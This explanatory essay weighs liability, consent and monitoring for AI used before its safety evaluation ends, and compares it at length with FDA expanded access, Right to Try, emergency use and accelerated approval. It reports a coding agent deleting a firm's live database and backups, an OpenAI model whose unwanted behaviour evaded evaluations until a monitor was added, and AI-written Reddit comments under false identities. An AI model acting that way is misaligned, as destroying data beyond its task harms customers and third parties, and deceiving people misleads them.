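# Who bears the risk when customers use AI before its safety evaluation is finished

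## Early access and the three duties to be divided

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models usually evaluate a new model's safety before they sell it. They test what the model can do and how it behaves so they can decide whether to release it. Early access means that customers use a capability before this evaluation is complete. Companies offer it under labels such as "preview" or "beta", and customers accept because they want the capability sooner. Somebody then bears the risk of a fault that the remaining tests would have found.

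Several parties may be involved when a model causes harm. A developer trains the model and offers it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital or a software firm, uses it in its own business or builds it into a product. A user relies on that product. A third party has no contract with the developer or the deployer but can still be harmed by the product.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car-rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks on its own. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. During a routine task, the agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When renters arrived to collect their cars, staff could not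 match them with a booking, TechRound reported.

The parties differed in what they knew and what they could have prevented. Anthropic knew how the model had behaved in its tests, but not how PocketOS had arranged its systems. Cursor had designed the agent and could have made it harder for the agent to delete data without a person's approval. Railway, which hosted the data, knew what the agent's access token allowed. In Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says his firm did not know this. He says it had created the token to manage web domains, and Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete live data. That is one side's account, and PocketOS could have kept a more recent copy elsewhere, since its last available backup was three months old. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* reports that Railway later helped to recover data and patched its safeguards.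 The renters did not know about any of these problems and could not have prevented the loss.

Claude Opus 4.6 was on general release. If it had been a preview, the developer would also have known that some tests were still running, and no one further along the chain would have known unless the developer told them. The parties would have the same relationships if PocketOS were a hospital and the renter a patient, but restoring a backup could not undo harm to the patient.

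### Four states of an evaluation

People call a product "untested" in four situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes the evaluation has not begun. This can happen with a single capability of a well-studied model, for instance when a chatbot that passed its tests gains the ability to operate a computer. Nobody has estimated the new risk, so the developer can honestly tell customers only that it does not know how large the risk is.

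While a safety evaluation is unfinished, the developer knows more than the customer. The developer has some results and knows which questions are open. It can also tell the customer when it expects answers and which answers would make it withdraw the product, so that the customer can plan.

When an evaluation is finished but unpublished, the developer knows the results and the customer does not. This is not strictly early access, but it looks much the same to a hospital choosing a model. To fix it, the developer only has to release its system card, the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

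An evaluation that is finished but too short is the hardest kind to recognise as inadequate, because a report exists and the model has passed. The length of the testing matters as much as whether anyone ran a test. If a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions will miss it about nine times in ten, while a product with a million sessions a day will produce it about a hundred times daily.

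### Responsibility, consent and monitoring

Responsibility for harm is the duty to compensate for a loss. The law or a contract can place that duty on someone who is not to blame.

The duty to obtain consent requires telling people about the known risks and what is not yet known, then leaving them free to refuse. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) says that computing researchers should get informed consent for interventions that affect individuals, unless the risks of going without it are minimal or outweighed by the benefits. Consent is difficult to obtain from people who never meet the developer. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for AI regulation, distinguishes the "users" of an AI product, meaning the organisations that buy it, from its "subjects",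 the people on whom they use it. A hospital that accepts preview terms has consented as a user, but the patients who are its subjects have not consented.

Even if every individual consents, some harms might go unaddressed. Researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its members. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of those comments, records the members' objections, including the lack of consent and the false identities the AI adopted. It adds that rules built around individual consent may overlook harm to a community and its norms.

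Monitoring means comparing what happens in use with what the earlier risk analysis predicted, and looking for risks that nobody predicted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of data for this: where firms have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents occur and with what effects. No single party is likely to hold all of it. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track the system's stability and any drift in its behaviour, while the organisations that adopt it check whether it is safe in their daily work. The same paper warns that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, and that data held separately by different organisations may hinder monitoring. A duty to monitor is therefore of little use unless the parties must also share what they find.

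### How a loss finds its payer

When no contract covers a harm, the injured person usually turns to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The most common tort claim is negligence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a claimant in the United States generally has to show: a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damage. The standard of care is that of a reasonable person, so good intentions are no defence. In the leading case, a farmer honestly tried his best to prevent a hayrick from catching fire but made matters worse, and he was held liable when his neighbour's cottages burnt (*Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

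In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing costs $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $200 million loss. PL is $2 million, so skipping the month is negligent. If the chance were 0.1%, PL would be $200,000 and skipping it would be reasonable. Early access makes the formula awkward to apply because the unfinished evaluation was going to measure P. A court can still ask whether measuring P was a precaution worth taking, but the injured person has to argue the point without the data.

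Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) give an example in which this changes the decision to go ahead with an activity. The activity is worth 100 to the operator, proper care costs 80, and accidents will still cost others 30. Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing for those accidents, so it gains 20 and goes ahead, although society loses 10. Under strict liability, the operator faces the full cost of 110 and does not go ahead. Under negligence, a developer could likewise test with all reasonable care and still launch a product it should have held back.

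American courts moved towards strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove that manufacturers were negligent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the doctrine later moved back towards negligence, so that claimants must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed, for a design defect, or that the warning was inadequate, for a warning defect. Liability is still truly strict only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design. Faults in an AI model probably resemble design defects, since every customer receives the same model, so strict liability would protect customers less than its name suggests.

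Contracts then shift the loss among the companies. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from a claim, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. If a hospital pays an injured patient $500,000 and its contract caps the developer's liability at $10,000, the hospital bears at least $490,000. The cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Tort duties exist before any agreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, although parties can often change the duties they owe each other by contract. Schäfer and Schönenberger find that under strict liability an injurer who pays less than the full damage takes too little care. A low cap can have that effect on a developer whenever the claim reaches it through the deployer.

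When several parties share the fault, the rule for dividing liability can determine whether the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a $100,000 injury for which the victim bears 1% of the fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. The rich defendant owes $1,000 under proportionate liability, but under joint and several liability the victim can collect $99,000 from that defendant alone. This difference would matter when a small deployer with little money has built on a large developer's model.

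An AI cannot be a defendant, but some people blame it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American volunteers to act as jurors in short written cases, and about 36% of those whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that the AI could bear none and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of going entirely to the deployer. Much of this was rescaling of the remaining shares, and on a stricter count the figure was 27%. The volunteers read a paragraph at home rather than sitting through a trial, but the result suggests that injured people may lose compensation for what the AI did.

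Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, proposed placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at least expense, rather than starting from fault. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that the aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, spreading the losses and administering the system. Companies in an early-access programme can work out beforehand which of them is the cheapest avoider, whereas strangers who collide on a road rarely know this in advance. In the PocketOS case, a newer backup or a warning from Railway about the token would have cost very little. For a flaw inside a model, the cheapest avoider will usually be the developer, because only the developer can retrain it. Some losses occur although everyone took proper care, and the law has traditionally left these entirely with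 either the injurer or the victim. *Sharing Residual Liability* examines whether the two should split them, a question that arises when nobody knew about a fault.

### Arguments for and against early access

Developers defend gradual release, which they call iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for it: the company learns about safety and misuse from real use, society has time to adapt, and people get the benefits. The first reason depends on how AI develops. OpenAI once expected a sudden leap to human-level AI and at first withheld its GPT-2 model out of caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. The learning argument would be much weaker if progress came in leaps after all, because experience with today's model would be a poor guide to the next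 one.

OpenAI has since reported a case that supports early access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour that appeared once the model was in limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Some faults evidently show up only in use. But this use was internal and monitored, and OpenAI could stop it at once. The episode is therefore good evidence for a small supervised trial, but much weaker evidence for selling an unfinished capability to thousands of businesses.

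Critics reply that early access turns customers into test subjects. OpenAI itself writes that "we must test systems in the real world", and if ordinary use is a test, the people exposed to it have a claim to the information and choice that research subjects receive. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). An unfinished evaluation is unlikely to provide such evidence, so under that standard a gap in the tests would favour release.

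The other objection is that an AI developer already earning revenue from a preview has less to gain from the remaining tests. A good result changes little, and a bad one may force it to withdraw a product that customers have come to depend on. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell its product until the regulator is satisfied. The AI Now Institute concludes that a regulator's power and a company's reasons to comply both peak just before market entry, and that the regulator's ability to act drops significantly afterwards. Reputation and the prospect of lawsuits still give the developer reasons to complete the tests, though the strength of those reasons depends on who would have to pay.

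### Medicine as a comparison

Medicine has dealt for decades with people who want a product before its trials are over, and it has written rules for each of the three duties. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with making companies produce knowledge about their own drugs by barring sales until they do. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, finds the analogy between AI and drugs useful because it highlights the need for rigorous validation, proof of effectiveness, transparency and monitoring after a product reaches the market, but cautions against extending it uncritically.

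One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug harms mainly the person who takes it, so that person's consent covers most of the risk. Drugs can harm others too, as when antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, but AI routinely puts people other than its users at risk, such as the renters at the counter.

A drug's composition and dose also stay fixed, and a significant change in formulation triggers a new regulatory review, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes. AI products keep changing because developers release new versions and deployers rewrite their instructions to the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives these changes as a reason to treat testing as a continuous process. A customer's consent to one version is therefore little evidence of consent to a later one.

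AI is easier to control than a pill that a patient has already swallowed, in that a developer running a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer at once. This strengthens the case for making that developer monitor the model. The developer loses this power if it has published the model for others to download, and a sudden shutdown can do harm in a hospital that relies on the system.

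Much AI needs no approval. Sriram Krishnan, then the outgoing White House adviser on AI, said in July 2026 that the US administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The government completed a framework for testing the most advanced models that August, but it is voluntary, and the White House had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Medical AI is a partial exception, since the FDA oversees many such tools. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

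## Unapproved drugs: expanded access, Right to Try and emergency use

The FDA approves new drugs on evidence from clinical trials, which have three phases (Bodie 2021, *Expanded Access and Right to Try*). In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of volunteers to find a workable dose and the acute side effects. Phase 2 is a first test of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 is large enough to measure the effect statistically. Patients who want the drug before approval normally join a trial, but some cannot, because the trial is full or excludes people at their stage of the disease.

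These patients may be able to get the drug through expanded access, which the FDA supervises, or under the Right to Try Act of 2018, which doesn't require FDA permission. In a public health emergency, the FDA can also authorise an unapproved product for general use. The routes differ in who compensates an injured patient, what the patient must know before agreeing, and who has to look for harm.

### Expanded access

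Expanded access is the use of an investigational drug, one still under study, mainly to treat a patient rather than to learn about the drug. The FDA explains who qualifies in its guidance *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (revised April 2026). The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory treatment. A disease is immediately life-threatening if death is reasonably likely within months or the patient will probably die early without prompt treatment. The patient must also be unable to get the drug through a trial, and supplying it must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

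The doctor decides whether the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. The FDA then decides separately whether the possible benefit justifies the risk, partly because it may have information about the drug that neither the doctor nor the company has. Much of that information is confidential, so when the FDA disagrees with the doctor, it usually cannot explain why. The patient therefore depends on a reviewer who has seen evidence the doctor may never see, while customers who use an AI model before its safety evaluation is finished usually have no such reviewer.

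The FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. Access for an intermediate-size group requires enough evidence of safety at the planned dose and duration to justify a clinical trial in roughly that many people. It also requires early clinical evidence that the drug works, or at least a plausible pharmacological effect. For widespread use, the drug must be in a controlled trial designed to support approval, or have completed its trials while the sponsor pursues approval with due diligence. Staged access to AI models follows a similar principle, but the developer itself usually decides when it has enough evidence to admit more customers.

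#### The sponsor and the doctor

The sponsor takes responsibility for the drug's use. It must report certain harms to the FDA, check that the doctors are qualified, and give them the information they need to keep the risk down. It must also keep its FDA application active until treatment and safety monitoring end. The treating doctor reports adverse events to the sponsor, keeps case records, obtains the patient's consent and arranges ethics review.

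The manufacturer is usually the sponsor of a drug in development, but when the drug is for a single patient, the doctor typically applies and takes on the duties of both sponsor and investigator. The doctor fills in a form that takes about 45 minutes, and the manufacturer writes a letter that allows the FDA to consult its existing file. The company that knows the drug best can therefore supply it without becoming the sponsor of that patient's treatment.

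This places a good deal of the monitoring on people who seldom do it. *Early access provision* (Krendyukov, Singhvi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed physicians about programmes of this kind, half of them in Europe and three-quarters cancer specialists. Of the 148 who completed the survey, 56% handled no more than two requests a year, and about half rated their understanding of how to report serious adverse events as average or worse. The researchers contacted 3,258 physicians, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than the rest, so physicians' actual understanding may be lower.

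#### Ethics review

An institutional review board, the committee that protects people in medical research, must normally approve the treatment before it starts. The board must review treatment for a group of patients at a meeting with a majority of its members present, but for one patient the FDA will accept the agreement of the chair or another designated member. In an emergency, the doctor can begin as soon as the FDA agrees by telephone, but must tell the board within five working days and send the FDA a written application within 15.

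Outside emergencies, a new application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or allows an earlier start. The FDA considers it inappropriate to waive a full board meeting for larger groups. The rules are therefore most flexible when only one patient is exposed and delay could be fatal.

#### Consent and the right to sue

Expanded access is legally a clinical investigation, so the federal consent rules for research apply even though the purpose is treatment. The FDA's model consent form for individual patients states that the FDA has not approved the drug as safe and effective, that the disease may get worse, and that the drug may have unknown side effects, including effects on future health. Patients may refuse treatment, or stop later, without losing any other benefits they are entitled to. The doctor agrees to tell them about new risks that emerge during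 treatment. The form also warns that the FDA may stop the treatment because of confidential information that the doctor does not have.

Patients who sign the consent form do not give up their right to sue. A federal regulation (21 CFR 50.20) forbids wording in the form that waives or appears to waive patients' legal rights, or that releases or appears to release the doctor, the sponsor or the institution from liability for negligence. The ban on apparent waivers matters because patients who believe they have signed away their claims may never consult a lawyer, even if a court would have ignored the clause.

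Under the rule, patients can sign a consent form accepting that a drug may harm them in unpredictable ways, but the form cannot also have them accept the risk of careless treatment. If the form warns of kidney damage and the patient's kidneys fail, the warning will probably defeat a claim that nobody mentioned the risk. But the signature is no defence if the kidneys failed because the clinic gave ten times the planned dose. No comparable federal rule governs the contracts under which AI companies offer preview services.

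Section 50.20 preserves claims for negligence but does not make anyone pay when nobody was negligent. In its model form, the FDA tells the doctor to describe whatever compensation is available, and its sample wordings differ widely. Under one, the institution pays to treat any injury the drug causes, while under another, the patient or the insurer receives the bill "in the ordinary manner". An injured patient may therefore have to pay for the consequences of a risk that nobody could have foreseen, if the form gave notice of it.

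The company does not profit from the arrangement either. Bodie explains that the FDA may let a sponsor charge for the drug, but only to cover the direct costs of making it available, not development costs. The FDA can also halt a widespread programme if the sponsor is not pursuing approval with due diligence. These rules preserve the company's reason to finish its trials, whereas a paid AI preview can weaken a developer's reason to finish its safety evaluation.

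#### What the monitoring can find

A sponsor must quickly report any serious and unexpected reaction if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. When a single patient's treatment ends, the sponsor sends the FDA a written summary of the results, including adverse effects. Programmes that last a year or more need annual reports.

The FDA acknowledges that data from expanded access usually prove little. The patients are often sicker than those in trials, and may have other illnesses or be taking other drugs. There is generally no control group, so it is hard to tell whether the drug or the disease made a patient worse. The agency says it knows of a small number of cases in which the data helped it assess a drug, and a very small number in which they contributed to the safety information on the approved label.

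Expanded access data occasionally help support a drug's approval. Krendyukov and colleagues give the example of lutetium Lu 177 dotatate, a radioactive drug for tumours of the digestive tract and pancreas. A randomised trial supplied the main evidence for its approval, and the FDA supplemented it with a study based on expanded access. An AI developer that hopes to learn about safety from ordinary customers faces a similar difficulty unless it can compare the results with what would have happened without the model.

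#### The company's freedom to refuse

The FDA cannot compel a company to supply its drug. Bodie describes a seven-year-old boy with cancer who caught an infection after a bone marrow transplant in 2014. No antibiotic worked, and his doctors thought an experimental antiviral might. The FDA had the authority to permit its use, but the manufacturer, which was still testing the drug, declined to provide it. The company agreed after the case drew national attention.

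Since then, Congress has required companies that develop drugs for serious diseases to publish their policy on such requests. The policy is due by the start of the first Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial or within 15 days of certain FDA designations that speed up development, whichever comes first. Companies can still refuse requests, and Bodie lists several reasons they do: short supplies, too few staff and facilities, fear of liability, and concern about how the FDA might use bad results.

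### The record of expanded access

The FDA authorises about 99% of the single-patient requests it receives. According to *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, a 2026 article by FactCheck.org, it authorised 7,110 of 7,176 in fiscal years 2010 to 2015 and 17,806 of 17,964 in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. In the earlier period, the median time for a non-emergency request was four days, and the FDA usually granted emergency requests immediately by telephone.

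These figures leave out patients whom the company turned away, so they don't show how many patients got the drug they wanted. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies refuse far more often than the FDA does. The figures also don't show that the FDA's review is a formality, because they count a request as approved even if the FDA corrected it before authorising it. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University working group on access to unapproved drugs, says the agency can use confidential data from trials and from other patients to require changes to a treatment plan before it agrees. The percentages don't cover what happened to the patients afterwards.

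Some companies fear that a bad outcome in a very sick patient will hurt the drug's chances of approval. Krendyukov and colleagues consider this fear unfounded. They report that over ten years, which they do not date, only two of 11,000 requests led to a clinical hold on a company's drug because of adverse events. A clinical hold is an FDA order that stops a study from starting or continuing. In both cases, development continued after the company dealt with the problem. The FDA's *Expanded Access* page for industry lists the same two holds and gives a rate of 0.2%. That rate is consistent with dividing by the more than 1,000 commercial drug applications involved. Two holds among the more than 10,000 patient requests would be about 0.02%.

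Two holds in a decade is good evidence that supplying a drug outside trials rarely threatens its development. The low number is weak support for the drugs' safety, because holds would be rare even if some of the drugs did considerable harm. The FDA does not intend to impose a hold solely because of an adverse event in expanded access, and such events are hard to attribute to the drug.

### The Right to Try Act

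The campaign for access to unapproved drugs without going through the FDA began in the states. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market research and litigation group, circulated a model law and presented the issue as a matter of individual freedom. Bodie notes that forty states had passed such laws before the federal one. Congress then passed the *Right to Try Act of 2017*, which President Trump signed in May 2018.

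Under the Right to Try Act, a patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two points, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The drug must have completed Phase 1 and be in active development, with either an application for approval filed or a trial under way that could provide the main evidence for one. It must not be approved for any use, which excludes drugs the FDA has approved on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage.

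After Phase 1, researchers still have to gather most of the evidence on whether the drug works, and any evidence of harms too rare to show up in a small trial. Expanded access can also begin early, but it requires the FDA to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the particular patient.

#### Consent without the research rules

The Right to Try Act requires the patient's written informed consent but does not define informed consent. It also exempts these treatments from the federal consent rules, the ethics-board rules and most of the rules on investigational drugs. Federal law therefore does not specify which risks and unknowns the consent form must cover, and no ethics board has to check whether the patient received a fair account. The exemption also removes section 50.20's ban on waivers of legal rights, although the Act leaves patients with few claims to waive.

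Under the Right to Try Act, a company must still follow the FDA's rules on labelling an investigational drug, may not promote it as safe or effective, and may charge no more than its direct costs, so it cannot profit from the sale. The Act mainly removes the outside review of whether a particular treatment is wise and whether the patient understands it.

#### Liability and bad outcomes

The Right to Try Act protects a manufacturer or sponsor from liability for what it does in supplying the drug, even if it is reckless or grossly negligent, as long as the supply complies with the Act. Doctors, pharmacists and other individuals are protected too, but they remain liable for gross negligence, reckless or wilful misconduct, and intentional wrongs. A patient therefore has no claim if a doctor makes an ordinary careless mistake with the dose, but may have one if the doctor ignores an obvious danger.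 Nobody is liable for refusing to provide the drug.

Under the statute's wording, a patient who never gave written consent is not an eligible patient, so a company that supplied the drug might lose its immunity. The company's immunity would then depend on paperwork it did not prepare, which may be one reason for a cautious company to doubt how well the Act protects it. However, the Act preserves ordinary claims only where its terms do not apply.

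Congress also barred the FDA from using a patient's outcome to delay a drug's approval or counting it against the drug, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety or the sponsor asks for it to be used. To use an outcome on safety grounds, the FDA must give the sponsor a written public health justification, and the director of the centre that reviews the drug, or someone more senior, must make the decision. Companies report only once a year on the number of doses and patients, the uses, and any serious adverse events they know of, so a report could reach the FDA many months after a death.

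Read literally, the safety exception is broad enough to let the FDA consider an important finding. But under Right to Try, the FDA must first justify counting an adverse event against the drug, whereas under expanded access it can consider the event in the ordinary way and decide how much it proves.

### Whether the liability shield increased access

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from 30 May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. These 21 entries may include the same drug more than once if it was supplied in more than one period. The FDA did not use the clinical outcomes in any of the 21 cases, either to determine safety or at the sponsor's request.

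The summary gives the number of drugs, not patients, so it doesn't show how many people received treatment or whether it helped them. Companies must report the number of patients to the FDA, but the Act does not require the agency to publish it. FactCheck.org asked the FDA and the White House for the number, but neither provided it. The White House also offered no evidence for President Trump's statement that the law had saved thousands of lives. The Goldwater Institute says patient privacy laws prevent it from tracking use.

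Even without patient numbers for Right to Try, the available figures suggest that it has been used less than expanded access. The FDA authorised 17,806 single-patient expanded access requests in the fiscal years 2019 to 2023. To match that, Right to Try would have needed almost 850 patients for each of its 21 drugs, over a somewhat longer period. *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* cites a survey of 238 community oncologists in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. The survey covers only one specialty and counts attempts, not treatments.

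Fear of lawsuits does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since most companies evidently did not move to the route that gave them immunity. Companies have continued to supply drugs through expanded access, even though this means giving up the Act's protection and accepting the FDA's involvement. Bateman-House's explanation is that a company that needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug has little to gain from avoiding the agency beforehand, and that the FDA's confidential data may help the company treat the patient more safely. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said that they support FDA oversight of such use.

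Doctors have also been reluctant to use the Right to Try Act. Barbara Bierer of Harvard Medical School and her co-authors attribute this partly to the loss of regulatory and ethical oversight. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes the Act, saying it drops patient protections without improving access. Review by the FDA and an ethics board, which the Act removes, may reassure a doctor deciding whether to give a dying patient a poorly understood drug.

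The comparison cannot isolate the shield's effect, because the Act changed the rules on liability, consent and evidence together, and expanded access was already available and the FDA rarely refused it. Some of the 21 drugs might never have reached patients without the shield, but a lack of immunity cannot have been what stopped most companies from providing their drugs. Immunity doesn't relieve shortages of supplies or staff, and a company that wants to keep every dose for its trials can still refuse.

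Supporters have reached a similar view of why use is low. Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon at the libertarian Cato Institute who supported the Act, wrote in *Reason* magazine in May 2026 that the Act gives patients permission to seek unapproved drugs but rarely leads to access. He still supports the concept and wants changes to the law. He also thinks the campaign for the Act helped indirectly, by telling doctors and patients about expanded access and pressing the FDA to simplify its application.

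Consistent with that, requests rose from an average of about 1,200 a year in fiscal years 2010–2015 to about 3,600 a year in 2019–2023. The federal Act can explain only part of the increase, because the FDA introduced its shorter application form in June 2016, two years before the Act became law. The campaign in the states was already well under way by then and may have contributed. Bateman-House accepts that the publicity probably raised awareness, but points out that these patients were asking for something already available to them.

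### Emergency use in the COVID-19 pandemic

Expanded access and Right to Try serve people who are already seriously ill. In the pandemic, governments wanted whole populations to take new vaccines, and most recipients were healthy. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

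When the FDA authorises a product for emergency use, it sets conditions so that, as far as practicable, recipients learn that the product has only an emergency authorisation, what its significant risks and benefits are, how much is still unknown, and that they may refuse. They do not go through the full consent procedure for research. For the COVID-19 vaccines, manufacturers and the clinics and pharmacies that gave the injections also had to report serious adverse events to a national database. Emergency use therefore has a less demanding consent procedure than expanded access but more monitoring than Right to Try.

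#### Legal immunity and a public fund

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 allows the health secretary to issue a declaration protecting those who make, distribute or administer emergency "countermeasures", such as vaccines, treatments and tests, from almost all claims for injuries these products cause. The exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which is much harder to prove than negligence. Injured people can instead apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program.

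Congress had already made a similar exchange for routine vaccines. It limited lawsuits against manufacturers because it feared that litigation could cause vaccine shortages, and it created a compensation programme for the injured (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That programme does not cover COVID-19 vaccines, so people who believe one has injured them have to apply to the countermeasures fund.

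This arrangement is defensible because a vaccinated person may protect others as well, so it is fair for the public to share the cost of the rare injuries. A government that asks a company to produce hundreds of millions of doses quickly also has reason to remove a risk that might make the company hesitate. But immunity removes one of the company's reasons to be careful, leaving the FDA's review, the company's reputation and the threat of lost sales as the checks on its conduct. How fair the arrangement is to patients depends on whether the fund pays those who are injured.

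#### Claims filed, decided and paid

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the fund, publishes claim figures in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). By 1 June 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 products, 11,055 of them about vaccines. HRSA had decided 7,407 claims and found 109 of those (about 1.5%) eligible for compensation. Of the eligible claims, it had paid 60 and had yet to settle the amount for 45. The other four claimants had no expenses that the fund covers.

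Of the 7,298 claims that HRSA denied, 2,944 failed because the medical records did not arrive and 2,633 because the claimant missed the deadline. These two reasons account for about three-quarters of the denials. Another 264 claims specified a product that the fund does not cover, or specified no product. The remaining 1,457 failed because the claimant could not meet the standard of proof or had not suffered a covered injury. Counting only those claims and the 109 that succeeded, the success rate was about 7%.

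The counts do not measure how many people COVID-19 products injured. Claimants report their own injuries, and when millions of people receive an injection, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, so HRSA does not accept timing alone as proof. A claim filed too late may still have been genuine. The counts also cover the whole emergency, including the use of products that the FDA had fully approved by then.

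The fund was not designed to handle this many claims. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the fund had received 13,333 pandemic-related claims, compared with 491 claims in its first decade. HRSA had decided about a quarter of the pandemic claims by June 2024, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). Two years later, it had decided just over half.

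The rules also make claims hard to win. A claimant generally has one year from the date of the dose to file, even if symptoms appear or a doctor suspects the cause only later. The claimant must show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. For a new product, that evidence may take more than a year to gather because the studies that would provide it are still under way. The fund can pay unreimbursed medical expenses, lost earnings and, to survivors, a death benefit, but it pays nothing for pain. No court can review HRSA's decision.

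An injury table would make some claims easier by listing injuries that the fund will presume a product caused if they begin within a set time, so claimants don't have to prove the cause. The US health department planned to propose a table for COVID-19 products in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027, according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, a July 2026 report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP expected the table to include vaccines, which carry a rare risk of heart inflammation, particularly in young men. The planned proposal date was nearly six years after the first emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine.

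| Route | Who consents | Who reviews | Who reports harm | Who pays for an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | The patient, under the federal consent rules and without waiving legal rights | The FDA and an ethics board; for one patient, a single board member may be enough | The doctor to the sponsor, and the sponsor to the FDA; the doctor is often both | The patient or insurer, unless the institution agrees to pay or a negligence claim succeeds |
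| Right to Try | The patient, in writing, with no federal rule on what the form must contain | A doctor certifies eligibility; neither the FDA nor an ethics board reviews the treatment | The manufacturer or sponsor, in a yearly summary to the FDA | The patient or insurer; there is no claim against a manufacturer that complied, and none against a doctor short of gross negligence |
| Emergency use (COVID-19 vaccines) | The recipient, who receives information on benefits, risks and unknowns and may refuse | The FDA, once for the whole population | Manufacturers and vaccination providers | The public fund, if the claim qualifies; otherwise the recipient or insurer, except after wilful misconduct |

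## Accelerated approval and its late confirmatory trials

Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug for ordinary sale before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better, and the company has to find out afterwards. Drugs that patients receive through expanded access, Right to Try or an emergency authorisation, by contrast, are still unapproved. The agency introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when the length of conventional trials was keeping new treatments from dying patients. About 200 drugs are now on sale under the pathway, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of drugs.

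Accelerated approval is the early-access route in medicine that most resembles selling an AI model before its safety evaluation is finished. The company sets the drug's price, any doctor can prescribe it, and the missing evidence is due later.

### The bargain

For traditional approval, a company has to show a clinical benefit, meaning an effect on how patients feel, function or survive. That can take years to measure. For accelerated approval, the company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. Neither federal law nor the FDA defines how likely that has to be, as the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) points out in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

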